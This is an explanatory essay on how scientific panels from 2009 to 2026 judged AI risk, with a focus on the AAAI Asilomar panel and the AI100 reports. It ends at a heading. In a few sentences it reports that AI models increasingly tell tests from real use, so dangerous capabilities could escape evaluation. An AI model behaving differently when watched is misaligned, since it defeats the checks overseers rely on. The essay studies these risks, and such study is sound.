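# How Perceived Slow Progress Shaped Scientific Bodies' Judgments of AI Risk

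## What is a scientific risk judgment, and where does the pace of progress enter it?

A scientific risk judgment is a scientific body's stated view of how likely a harm is, how serious it would be, and how soon anyone needs to act on it. A scientific body is a learned society, expert panel or government science council whose members issue a joint assessment. Since 2009, several such bodies have told governments and the public how worried to be about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people across most cognitive tasks, though their definitions differ. Several of the early judgments were reassuring, and some of their writers remarked that the field was moving slowly, or only in narrow areas. Progress then sped up. Whether slow progress was what reassured the experts, and whether it should have, depends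 on what goes into such a judgment.

### Who writes them

Learned societies, the professional associations of a field, took up the subject first. In 2008, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. Its members, prominent AI researchers, conferred by email and phone for some months and met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, by the co-chairs Horvitz and Selman (2009), gave an interim account that August.

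A panel like AAAI's disbands after it reports. Eric Horvitz, who commissioned that panel as AAAI's president, wanted something more durable. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the resulting plan back to the panel. Stanford University accepted the plan in 2014. Under the program, known as AI100, a standing committee frames the questions and recruits a study panel every five years to answer them.

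*A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) describes how the first of these panels worked. The organizers expected to have several years to prepare, but within months public interest in AI had grown so fast that they shortened the schedule. The seventeen panel members brainstormed online, drafted their sections in one day in February 2016, revised them, and chose the main messages at a final meeting in July. They deliberately gave little weight to positions they thought too optimistic or too pessimistic. That rule is sensible for a readable public report, but it is a drawback in a risk judgment because it tends to underweight unlikely but very bad outcomes.

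Governments can also ask their own advisers. The US National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) set a subcommittee to work on AI in 2016. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) reported that JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government mainly on defense, had reviewed AI for the Department of Defense.

International panels came last. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, started the *International AI Safety Report*, now in its second edition. A team of over 30 drafts the text, then outside specialists, companies, civil society groups and nominees of more than 30 countries and international organizations comment on it (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has ultimate responsibility. The United Nations has a separate panel of 40 members, chosen from over 2,600 applicants and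 in office since February 2026. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out five months later. The report reflects "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Readers of such a text learn what most members could accept, but much less about how far they disagreed.

Some of the same people serve on several of these bodies. Five of the seventeen members who signed the first AI100 report, *AI100 Study Panel Report 2016* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), had sat on the AAAI panel. Sheila McIlraith, another member of the AAAI panel, now chairs the AI100 standing committee. Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, which includes two of his senior advisers on the safety report. So when several bodies agree, that is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no people in common.

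### Likelihood, severity and urgency

Likelihood is the probability that a harm happens within some period, and severity is how bad it would be. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm, so a 2% chance of losing 1,000 lives and a 20% chance of losing 100 both come to 20 lives. According to Bengio and colleagues, the governments behind the safety report wanted institutions to act in proportion to the "severity and likelihood" of the risks.

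That formula leaves out when the harm might arrive. Urgency depends on how the time remaining compares with the lead time, the years needed to build up research, rules and institutions. If a harm could arrive in *T* years and preparation takes *L* years, the last safe moment to begin is *T* − *L* years from now. Suppose an asteroid is on its way and deflecting it takes 15 years of work. That work could wait 45 years if the asteroid were due in 60, but only one year if it were due in 16, even though the likelihood and severity of the impact would be the same.

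Nobody knows *T* for advanced AI, so a panel should estimate the probability that *T* is smaller than *L*. A panel might have a best guess of 40 years and still see a one-in-ten chance of arrival within 15. If the lead time is 15 years, there is a one-in-ten chance that even starting today is too late, which a reader couldn't tell from the best guess alone.

Scientific bodies often combine judgments about a harm's probability, severity and timing, so readers have to separate them. "There is no need for alarm" may mean that the harm is improbable, that it would be mild, or that it is a long way off, and only the last of these is directly about time.

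### Three ways in for pace

The pace of progress enters a risk judgment most obviously through timing, because the faster a field moves, the sooner it reaches a given capability. Estimates of that timing usually rely on extrapolation, which assumes that a past rate or trend will continue. The United Nations panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents (systems that plan and act toward a goal with little supervision) could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. That length more than tripled in a year, so it doubled in under eight months. Starting from half an hour, two more years of growth at the slower measured rate, doubling every seven months, would bring tasks to a little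 over five hours, most of a working day. At the faster measured rate, doubling every four months, they would reach 32 hours, most of a working week.

The pace of progress affects likelihood here only because the question has a deadline. Slow progress makes AGI less likely to arrive by 2040, for example, but has hardly any bearing on whether it ever arrives. An expert can use slow progress to argue that AGI won't arrive soon, but needs a further argument to conclude that it probably never will.

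A risk judgment also depends on how fast change comes once a capability exists, which can differ greatly from how fast the capability was developed. A field may progress slowly for thirty years and then transform an industry in two. The extreme case is the intelligence explosion, a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems and progress accelerates sharply. The AAAI panel had it on its agenda in 2009. Bengio and colleagues think progress between now and 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically, for example because AI speeds up AI research.

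The speed of adoption also matters. The United Nations panel notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, whereas the web took about 15 years to bring a billion people online. This comparison exaggerates how much faster ChatGPT spread, because the thresholds differ tenfold and its users already had the web. Faster change can make a risk more severe as well as more urgent, because employers, schools and courts have less time to adjust before the harm spreads.

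The last way pace enters a risk judgment is through warning time, the interval between the first clear sign of a danger and the danger itself. Waiting for the sign is a sound policy if that interval is longer than the lead time, and a gamble otherwise. Two of the recent panels call this problem an "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues write that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The United Nations panel adds that the evidence may come too late to use. Presenting that panel's report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told leaders that "the cost of waiting is rising".

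Slow progress does not guarantee warning of what comes next. It could be interrupted by a discontinuity, a jump in a measured trend equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. Even without a jump, there may be no warning if nobody can see the steps. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

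In 2009, a comparison by Horvitz and Selman explicitly tied urgency to the pace of research. They recalled that molecular biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 because they urgently needed to deal with fast-moving work on recombinant DNA. AI researchers, by contrast, described their own field's progress as "somewhat disappointing in its pace".

### A field of fits and starts

"Disappointing" describes perceived pace, meaning how fast experts feel their field is moving, not a measured rate. Those feelings, which grew out of the field's history, were for a long time almost the only evidence of pace. The AI Index, a yearly set of measurements that grew out of AI100, has existed only since 2017.

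- 1966: The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which the US National Academy of Sciences had set up, found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and saw no near prospect of improvement. American funding for it collapsed.
- 1973: The mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had nowhere produced the major impact its researchers had promised. The British government then withdrew support from most university work on AI.
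- 2012: A neural network with many layers won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and "deep learning" of this kind soon took over the field. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the JASON panel on these networks' "broad and unforeseen successes" since 2010.
- 2016: AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go.
- 2022: The company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. Its abilities came largely from scaling, that is, from more computing power and more data.
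- 2026: Agents became useful and AI systems proved open problems in mathematics. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, put agents' success rate on one benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) at 77.3%, up from 20% in 2025. Robots still managed only 12% of real household tasks.

ALPAC and Lighthill were judging whether AI was worth the money, not whether it was dangerous. But their reports made slow progress an official finding, and that affected people's careers. Researchers who remembered those years had good reason to distrust grand predictions, whether hopeful or fearful.

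### Three ways to be wrong

A judgment can be false, have poor support at the time it is made, or lead to poor recommendations. These faults need separate tests because any of them can occur without the others.

We can tell whether a flat prediction was false by comparing it with what happened. Probabilities are harder to check. If a panel gives something a 10% chance and it happens, the panel may have been unlucky, although a long run of such surprises would be strong evidence against its judgment. Many of the gravest AI risks also can't be checked yet because they could still happen. Neither the absence of a catastrophic loss of control by December 2026 nor rapid progress shows whether a panel was right to think such a loss unlikely.

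Whether a judgment is well supported depends on what its authors knew, or could have found out, on the day they signed it, not on whether it turned out to be true. Recommendations need a separate test because they depend on severity and lead time as well as likelihood. If a harm would cost $100 million and has a 2% chance of happening, a precaution that costs $1 million and reliably prevents it is worth taking. A panel that advised against it would be wrong even if its 2% estimate was exactly right.

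In 1966, ALPAC described the state of machine translation accurately, based on comparisons with human translators. Machine translation is now an everyday convenience, but it took decades to become one, so the committee was hardly wrong about the near term. It also recommended continued support for basic research on language and computers. The sponsors mostly noticed the discouraging part, which shows how much readers' impressions of a body's tone can differ from its advice.

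Hindsight bias makes this harder to apply fairly. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure historical episodes and told some of them how the episode had ended. Those who knew the ending rated it more probable than those who did not, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. Anyone who reads a 2009 report today knows about ChatGPT and may have the same bias. The best protection is to use only evidence from before the report's date and to check whether anyone competent disagreed at the time.

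Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, reports that the latest AI100 panel concluded, among other things, that few people predicted, even five years ago, where AI would be today. This is relevant to whether a mistaken panel was unreasonable, but it is not enough to excuse every panel, since a whole profession can share an avoidable mistake.

The choice of reports can mislead as badly as hindsight. Experts will always seem complacent if the sample contains only reports that proved too reassuring, and always too expectant if it contains only failed predictions of thinking machines. A fairer sample includes both reassuring and worried bodies, including some that expected too much of AI. The nine reports below span 2009 to 2026, but the sample is still lopsided because six come from American institutions, including all of those published before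 2025.

| Year | Body | Type of body | Question it was asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | AAAI panel on long-term AI futures | Learned society | What could AI's successes do to society, when might they come, and how valid are fears of losing control? |
| 2016 | AI100, first study panel | Standing study | What advances over 15 years could affect daily life in North American cities, and what should be done to shape them? |
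| 2016 | NSTC subcommittee on machine learning and AI | Government science council | What is the state of AI, what does it raise for society and policy, and what should federal agencies do? |
| 2017 | JASON | Government advisory panel | What is the state of AI research, and what use could the Department of Defense make of it? |
| 2021 | AI100, second study panel | Standing study | Fourteen questions, among them AI's main advances, open challenges and dangers |
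| 2025, 2026 | *International AI Safety Report* | International panel | What can general-purpose AI do, what risks does it pose, and how can people manage them? |
| 2026 | United Nations scientific panel | International panel | What are AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military? |
| 2026 | AI100, third study panel | Standing study | Twelve standing questions on advances, opportunities, dangers and effects, with a comparison to 2021 |

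Each panel's judgments depended partly on the questions it was asked. Grosz and Stone report that the 2016 panel was asked about city life over fifteen years, so its silence on a subject may reflect its instructions and not its opinion. The AAAI panel, however, was explicitly told to respond to fears about loss of human control, so what it wrote on that subject counts as a considered answer.

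## Why did the 2009 AAAI panel see no urgency?

The AAAI panel saw no urgency because its members generally doubted that people would lose control of AI and felt that their field was moving slowly. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University who chaired the panel with Eric Horvitz, later summarized the general sentiment in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*: AI required careful study, but there was "no high urgency for immediate action". The panel never published a full argument for this view, so the evidence for its reasons comes from an interim report of a few pages and from what members said elsewhere.

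### The members and their instructions

When Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, became AAAI's president, AI was only starting to be used in the real world. He recalls in *AI moment in time* that he chose "AI in the Open World" as the theme of his presidency. He meant AI that people could trust with real tasks, and he thought researchers had a duty to understand its effects on society.

The panel had 25 members, including its two chairs, and AAAI names 19 of them as present at Asilomar on February 21 and 22, 2009. Most were computer scientists, including Sebastian Thrun, who had led work on a self-driving car, and Andrew Ng, who would become one of the best-known advocates of deep learning. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen had just published a book on how to build machines that behave ethically. In *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Wallach and Allen (2009) noted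 that the list included no one from their field. So the panel knew a great deal about what AI could do in 2009, but few of its members had studied how it might go wrong.

AAAI gave the panel broad instructions to consider when AI might succeed, including the prospect of machines that match or surpass human intelligence, and whether guidelines or policies should constrain autonomous systems. The instructions cited the statistician I. J. Good, who had proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who had written of a "singularity", a point at which machines surpass people and the future becomes very hard to predict. AAAI also asked for a report on the "myths and potential realities of anxieties" about the long term. This wording allowed the panel to find the concerns either justified or unfounded, though "anxieties" is not a neutral word for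 a hypothesis under study.

The members divided the work among three subgroups. David McAllester, a machine-learning researcher, chaired the one on pace, concerns, control and guidelines, and David Waltz chaired the one on ethical and legal challenges. Milind Tambe's subgroup was titled "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing", but in their interim report the chairs called its subject "shorter-term challenges". They gave no estimate of when any major advance might come, although AAAI had asked about timing.

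### What the pace subgroup concluded

McAllester's subgroup started from popular expectations. The futurist Ray Kurzweil foresaw something close to utopia, while novels and films depicted robots escaping human control. The members thought that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists focused on such outcomes and overlooked the nearer effects of AI. They reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and research on rules for autonomous machines, some of it in the spirit of Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics. In the interim report for AAAI, the chairs recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems.

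A reason to doubt one of the radical outcomes may not apply to the others. People could lose control of a trading network or a weapons system that never improves itself, and machines could improve themselves rapidly while still following instructions. The chairs called the radical outcomes "low likelihood" but gave no reason for doubting any of them, and no probability or date. The phrase could mean one chance in ten this century or one in a million within twenty years, and a government would prepare very differently for those two risks.

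The subgroup still suggested outreach to explain the low likelihood of radical outcomes, share the rationale for scientists' "overall comfort", and turn attention toward shorter-term problems that people could act on. Some members also recommended research to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish its possible forms, which would help show how likely and how risky each form was. These recommendations are hard to reconcile, because it is too early to tell the public that an event is unlikely if nobody has defined it well enough to estimate its probability.

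The members might have replied that a vague claim deserves doubt until someone makes it precise. That is a fair reason to say that nobody has made the case for an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't show that one is improbable.

McAllester was much less skeptical than the summary suggests. He discussed the singularity with the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who wrote up the conversation that July in *The Singularity* (Fortnow, 2009). According to Fortnow, McAllester would not commit to a date, but thought it could happen within a couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. He expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, which they would notice when automated help systems actually helped. An "AI chain reaction" would come later, in which a computer improves itself and the improved version does the same. Fortnow disagreed completely, because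 he believed that people think in ways computers never can.

This is a blogger's account of an informal chat, and "could happen" within two decades is consistent with a low probability over that period. McAllester was discussing whether and when the event would happen, not whether it would cause harm. Even so, the chair of the subgroup on pace thought the event his colleagues doubted was certain to come. The word "overall" in the interim report allows for such disagreement but doesn't show how wide it was.

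### The comparison with 1975

The chairs came closest to explaining the lack of urgency when they compared their meeting with an earlier one at the same place. The earlier meeting grew out of experiments that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning on SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents. In June 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned him to object. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), Pollack worried that Berg would be putting the virus's genes into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and that such bacteria might conceivably cause cancer if they escaped. Berg postponed the work.

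Recombinant DNA technology, which joins genetic material from different organisms, arrived in 1973. Russo calls the response "remarkably swift" in *Reconsidering Asilomar*. In July 1974 a committee under Berg publicly called for a pause in some of the research, and the following February about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar to decide whether to end the pause.

Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference decided that most recombinant DNA research should go ahead with safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sorted experiments into four levels of risk and matched each with precautions. At the lowest level, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench. At the highest, they had to work behind air locks, shower on the way out, and use only organisms that could not grow outside the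 laboratory. A few experiments, including cloning genes for toxins, had to wait. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, the conference led the US National Institutes of Health to issue guidelines in 1976.

Horvitz and Selman chose Asilomar partly as a symbol of scientists taking responsibility for their work, as biologists had done there in 1975 over recombinant DNA. But they wrote that "the symbolism stops there". The biologists had met in haste, during a moratorium, while AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" that disappointed its own researchers.

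This contrast partly justifies less urgency. The biologists' experiments carried immediate risks to researchers and the public, as Selman pointed out in his slides, and containment was a practical way to reduce them. A moratorium on AI research would have made little sense in 2009, because AI laboratories had no comparable experiment to call off and the panel had no safeguard to recommend that was equivalent to the biologists' weakened bacterium.

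Pace is a much weaker ground. Berg and colleagues expected research to "develop very quickly", but they concluded from this that continuing reassessment was needed, for example at annual workshops. Their stated reason for caution was that they could not evaluate the hazards, so they wanted strict standards at first, which they could relax as they learned more. They also admitted that the people who built recombinant molecules did not generally study how bacteria survive in the wild, and asked for joint research with those who did. AI researchers in 2009 were about as ignorant of the intelligence explosion, which some of them thought nobody had properly defined. By the biologists' reasoning, that ignorance was a reason for caution whether progress was fast or slow.

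Horvitz and Selman did not discuss how long safeguards would take to develop either. In 1975 that time was short, because researchers were already breeding safer bacteria, and official guidelines followed within two years of the call for a pause. If learning to control very capable AI took decades, there might not be enough time even if the field advanced slowly.

Disappointment also depends on what people had hoped for. The chairs wrote that the pace disappointed AI scientists "given hopes and expectations over the years", and the field's founders had hoped for so much that even quick progress could fall short.

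But in the report's next sentence, the chairs described continuing advances in AI methods and "an acceleration in the fielding of real-world applications", some of them large. People were relying more on automation, and ready-made toolkits were letting developers outside research use sophisticated methods. For harms from ordinary systems in wide use, this faster adoption matters more than how slow research felt, and by the chairs' own account such harms were becoming more pressing. The growth in use fits the panel's preference for shorter-term problems better than the remark about disappointing progress does.

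The chairs said in 2009 that some members thought the study was taking place amid a perception of urgency among non-experts, and gave as examples Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of it. In the 1970s, as Berg later recalled in an essay for *Nature*, scientists themselves raised the alarm about recombinant DNA, not politicians, religious groups or journalists. According to Selman, the warnings about AI came from outside the field and struck the panel as too alarmist. People naturally take a colleague's warning more seriously than an outsider's, even though an outsider can be right. One of the insiders, McAllester, shared part of the outsiders' view.

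Later findings complicate the use of the 1975 conference as a model of justified urgency. Katja Grace studied the conference for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *New report* (2015) gives her conclusions. She found that the dangers behind it "turned out to be effectively nonexistent", and that experts disagree about whether the scientists should have known this at the time. The meeting seems to have improved laboratory safety in general, and it plausibly averted regulation, but Fredrickson describes about five years of angry dispute afterward. The biologists could judge from the fast pace of their field how soon they had to decide, but not whether the hazard was real. The AI panel could infer no more than this from slow progress in its own field.

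### What the panel wanted done anyway

Although the panel saw no urgency, its interim report contains a good deal of practical advice, some of it on the outcomes that members doubted.

| Concern | The panel's view | Its advice or suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Overall skepticism | Define the term and study its possible forms (some members only) |
| Large-scale loss of control | Overall skepticism | Research on understanding and verifying how complex systems can behave |
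| Malware that uses AI | No known cases, but easy to imagine | Security research before any evidence of such crimes |
| Reasoning that people can't follow | A worthwhile area for deeper investment | Machines that explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties |
| Costly mistakes by autonomous systems | Unclear who would be liable | Examine whether existing law applies, with help from legal scholars |
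| Machines that imitate feelings | Ethical and psychological effects unknown | Research with ethicists and psychologists |

The panel members imagined viruses and worms that would study a person or an organization for a long time, drawing on more and more sources of information, and then secretly take damaging actions. As far as the chairs knew, nobody had yet tried this, but they still recommended work on security, cryptography and intrusion detection "in advance of evidence of such criminal efforts".

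The panel was willing to prepare for cleverer computer viruses, which nobody had yet seen. It did not treat an intelligence explosion the same way, perhaps because its members could picture every step from the viruses of 2009 to cleverer ones, whereas nobody could lay out the steps from the programs of 2009 to machines that redesign themselves. It is reasonable to fund research first on harms that are easy to picture, but how easily a harm can be pictured is a poor guide to its probability, especially in a field where the next important method may be one that most experts have dismissed.

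The panel's advice on verification is also still sound. Verifying a system means showing in advance what it can and cannot do, and the panel wanted this in order to "minimize unexpected outcomes". The problem remains unsolved. The *International AI Safety Report* found that AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which is one way such checks can fail. More than a decade before ChatGPT, the members also discussed smooth transfers of control between machine and person, and systems that appear to care about their users but feel nothing.

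In the 2009 report, the chairs named no funding amounts, deadlines or responsible institutions, and they recommended no specific action that an individual AI researcher could take. Berg and colleagues, by contrast, had told individual laboratories which experiments they could run and what kind of containment they needed.

The interim report may have omitted one of the panel's findings. In 2015 Barbara Grosz, a panel member who by then chaired the committee running Horvitz's hundred-year study, presented a list of what the panel had found. It included "technical surprises that might lead to jump in capabilities", with deep learning as the example. If the panel did discuss such jumps in 2009, the chairs left them out of a report that relied on steady progress to explain the lack of urgency. But Grosz was speaking three years after deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition, so the example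 seems to come from hindsight, and the finding itself may too.

### Headlines, critics and a missing report

Horvitz and Selman first presented the study in public on July 15, 2009, at an AI conference in Pasadena, California. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), the conference's notice of the session, lists six other members as speakers, including Tambe and Waltz but not McAllester.

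Ten days later the *New York Times* published "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists it as press coverage, along with a *New Scientist* article that asked "What's the worst that could happen?" Fortnow thought the *Times* story read "a bit like a bad science fiction story". Fondazione Bassetti's *Will Machines Outsmart Humans* (2009), a commentary on the story, reported that the scientists had debated whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of control, and that they all agreed machines more intelligent than their makers were a long way off. McAllester's conversation with Fortnow makes it doubtful that they all agreed.

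The British press went further. Arlidge (2009), in *Scientists Fear a Revolt by Killer Robots*, wrote of a "secret meeting" of researchers who were privately worried about being outsmarted. The meeting had been closed to outsiders, but by then its members had discussed it in front of a conference audience. An Indian news agency passed the story on. Its version, Brahmand News' *Revolt by killer robots worries scientists*, opens with a "nightmare scenario" and ends by noting that the scientists dismissed fears of a singularity as fanciful. The panel had wanted to calm the public, but it set off a week or two of headlines about killer robots. The interim report is dated August, so its call for better communication may have been partly a response to them.

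More careful readers made the opposite complaint. Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, counted the panel among the "calming voices" in the title of *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (Hibbard, 2010). He argued that machines much more intelligent than people would probably exist within the lifetimes of children already born. He cited the physical basis of the mind and the ability of IBM's Watson program to play the quiz game *Jeopardy!* at the level of human champions. The mind's physical basis supports the view that such machines are possible, but is little evidence of when they will be built. Hibbard's argument about severity was stronger. He granted that people might never lose control of machines, but worried about what their owners would do with them, such as putting millions out of work or giving dictators unbeatable armies. Reassurance about loss of control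 does not address those harms.

Others objected that the panel had asked the public to feel as comfortable as it did without explaining why. One reader complained online that they could find nothing from the panel justifying its position. The complaint is fair, because the chairs had recommended "sharing the rationale" but the interim report does not contain one.

In 2012 a book of essays on the singularity reprinted AAAI's interim report with two commentaries. In one, the machine-learning researcher Itamar Arel read the report as a reflection of "disappointment and frustration" at the lack of a breakthrough, though he was guessing at the panel's state of mind from its text. He thought a breakthrough might well come fairly soon, and named deep learning as one promising line of work. He suggested that researchers assume human-level AI was plausible and ask how long people would have to influence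 its course. Arel was a competent contemporary with the same evidence as the panel, or a little more, and he did not take the slow years as a sign of what would follow. Vinge, whose writings had helped prompt the study, wrote the other commentary and was quite relaxed. He agreed with the panel that collaboration between people and machines was important, and saw no need for anyone to "cry in the wilderness" because he expected more and more people to join the effort, mostly for happy reasons.

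The reprint, published three years after the interim report, still described the final report as not yet issued. The final report seems never to have appeared. As of 2026, AAAI's page on the panel has the chairs' interim report and the slides from Pasadena, but nothing later. According to Selman, many AI researchers had changed their minds by about 2014 about how fast the field was moving. By then, the panel had still not published its fuller reasons for its earlier comfort.

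## What did official reports conclude between 2016 and 2018?

Official reports from 2016 to 2018 generally treated AGI as distant, but for different reasons. The US government's science council and the defense advisers in JASON pointed to a lack of progress toward AGI. Stanford's AI100 panel thought AI was advancing quickly but was reassured that each system was specialized. Two British reports mostly did not discuss AGI.

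### From the 2009 panel to AI100

In slides from December 2016, Horvitz explains why he wanted AI100 to keep repeating the AAAI panel's exercise. He thought the problems and opportunities of advancing AI were hard to anticipate, so the study needed a long institutional memory and an endowment to fund it for as long as Stanford exists.

According to both the slides and Barbara Grosz's 2015 list, the 2009 panel warned of a jump in capabilities. The slides also say that panel members disagreed about how much to worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than any person, which fits what David McAllester had told Lance Fortnow.

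Horvitz's founding memo for AI100 listed 18 topics, including warfare, criminal uses, safety and "loss of control of AI systems". The standing committee gave the first panel a much narrower brief on city life and left out military uses. The members therefore had no specific instruction to assess loss of control, but they did so in a few sentences near the front of their report.

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), contains both successful and failed predictions. In the preface, the committee hoped that the report would prove useful "for both its failures and successes" in prediction.

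### "No cause for concern"

The panel "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It added that nobody had built machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to in the near future. The AI agents of 2026 pursue goals, but people usually set them, so whether that prediction has failed depends on what counts as "self-sustaining".

The panel went further in its introductory chapter, which Stanford also published online as AI100's *Overview*, and wrote that no race of superhuman robots was "on the horizon or probably even possible". The pace of progress has no bearing on whether something is possible, and the panel offered no other argument. The claim also fits badly with the panel's own account of intelligence, in which a calculator and a human brain differ in "scale, speed, degree of autonomy, and generality", not in kind. If that is right,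 it's hard to see why engineers could not eventually build something that exceeds the brain on all four. The sentence begins by mentioning movies, so perhaps the panel meant only film robots. That claim is easier to defend, but it hardly addresses the serious arguments about AI risk, which don't depend on robots.

For *AI Wants to Be Your Bro, Not Your Foe* (2016), *MIT Technology Review* asked other researchers for their views. Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with threats to human survival, called the claim about superhuman robots "controversial". He noted that some AI researchers found it too pessimistic about the technology, and suggested that the panel had too hastily dismissed the risks of unforeseen technological shifts. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed that AI was no imminent threat,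 but objected that the panel's dismissal of people with long-term concerns implied there was "no long-term risk".

Russell was right that the panel had not shown this. Strictly, it had not claimed to, but it contrasted its finding with "the more fantastic predictions" in the popular press, and a reader could easily conclude that long-term worries were fanciful. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech who studies autonomous weapons, called the report a "refreshing change" from people who predicted humanity's demise.

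The panel stressed how specialized AI was, and slow progress played no obvious part in its reassurance. Its members wrote that each application typically took years of research and "careful, unique construction", and that they knew of no general-purpose AI. They described a field advancing at an "ever-accelerating pace", though they called its rate of progress over sixty years "patchy and unpredictable". They urged governments to acquire expertise because companies were putting AI to use so fast.

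The panel's description of AI as specialized was fair in 2016, when a company could not adapt a program that played Go to read X-rays. But the panel also expected growth in "similarly targeted applications", and that forecast was wrong. Specialization was a feature of the methods then in use, and by 2026 different methods had produced general-purpose models that could each translate a contract, write a program and tutor a student in chemistry.

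The panel also believed that AI improves continually and in small steps, and never delivers a life-changing product as "a bolt from the blue". ChatGPT partly supports this view, because language models had been improving for years before its release. But it still surprised most of the public, who had not followed that progress. Because the panel considered progress unpredictable, it had little basis for expecting progress always to be gradual.

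The panel's way of working may have encouraged that expectation. One member wrote for the Computing Research Association that each of them looked back to 2000 and forward to 2030 in an area they knew, and was surprised by how few disruptive ideas turned up. Yet the same account describes how self-driving cars had changed little in fifteen years until several developments came together and caused progress that "surprised even experts in the field". The panel's summary and overview show no sign that it considered whether general AI could advance in the same way.

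Another member, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, had told a conference in about 2015 that human-level AI would not exist even in twenty years "because our rate of progress is slow". Xconomy's *Artificial Intelligence, Today and in 2035, Still Not Human-Level Smart* reports his argument that better hardware had helped computers master chess, but AI was mostly a software problem, and an ill-defined one. He said nobody even knew how to formulate a task such as writing a newspaper article, so a computer had no chance at it. His twenty years are not up, but chatbots could write passable newspaper articles by 2022, largely because of scaling, which takes a great deal of hardware.

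The panel's policy advice was moderate. It wanted governments to hire people who understood AI, and more money for research on fairness, security, privacy and effects on society. It worried at least as much about overreaction. It warned that fear could slow AI down or "drive it underground", which would hinder work on safety, and that inappropriate regulation would be "a tragic mistake".

The panel did favor an early start on one long-term question. It thought AI might eventually become a radically different way of creating wealth, that everyone should have a share in it, and that it was "not too soon" to debate how to divide the proceeds. That is a sensible approach to a distant and uncertain change that society would need a long time to prepare for. A loss of control would also be such a change, but the panel did not call for a debate about it.

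### Where the panel expected too much

The same experts who did not foresee general AI were far too optimistic about self-driving cars. They wrote that self-driving transport would "soon be commonplace", and that people in cities would then own fewer cars and live farther from work. The table compares this and some of their other expectations with the situation ten years later.

| The panel's expectation in 2016 | Position in December 2026 |
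|---|---|
| Self-driving transport will soon be commonplace | Companies sell driverless taxi rides in several American cities, but people still drive themselves on most trips |
| By about 2030, traffic jams and parking problems become obsolete | Cities still have both |
| AI is about to replace taxi and truck drivers | People still do most of this work |
| Cost and technical limits keep robots to narrow jobs for the foreseeable future | Correct so far: robots still fail at most household tasks |
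| Each application needs years of dedicated research | One general-purpose model serves many applications |

The forecasts for 2030 cannot be judged for a few more years, and driverless taxis are spreading, but ten years is longer than experts implied when they said "soon".

Etzioni's own remarks show how unsettled the question was. At the conference in about 2015, he predicted that by 2035 driving in Seattle would be a hobby, like hunting, and invited the audience to make fun of him if he was wrong. By the autumn of 2016 he had just put his name to a report that expected self-driving transport to be ordinary before long. Yet in *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, a Scientific American interview from that autumn, he said that, knowing what he knew about computer vision, he would be "pretty uncomfortable" in a car with no steering wheel or brake pedal.

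The panel probably judged progress by what its members could already see, which would explain these errors better than simple pessimism. In 2016, prototype cars were already driving themselves on Californian streets, but there was no prototype of general-purpose AI to observe. The remaining difficulty for self-driving cars, handling the endless variety of rare situations on the road, was much less visible.

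### Two American reports that appealed to pace

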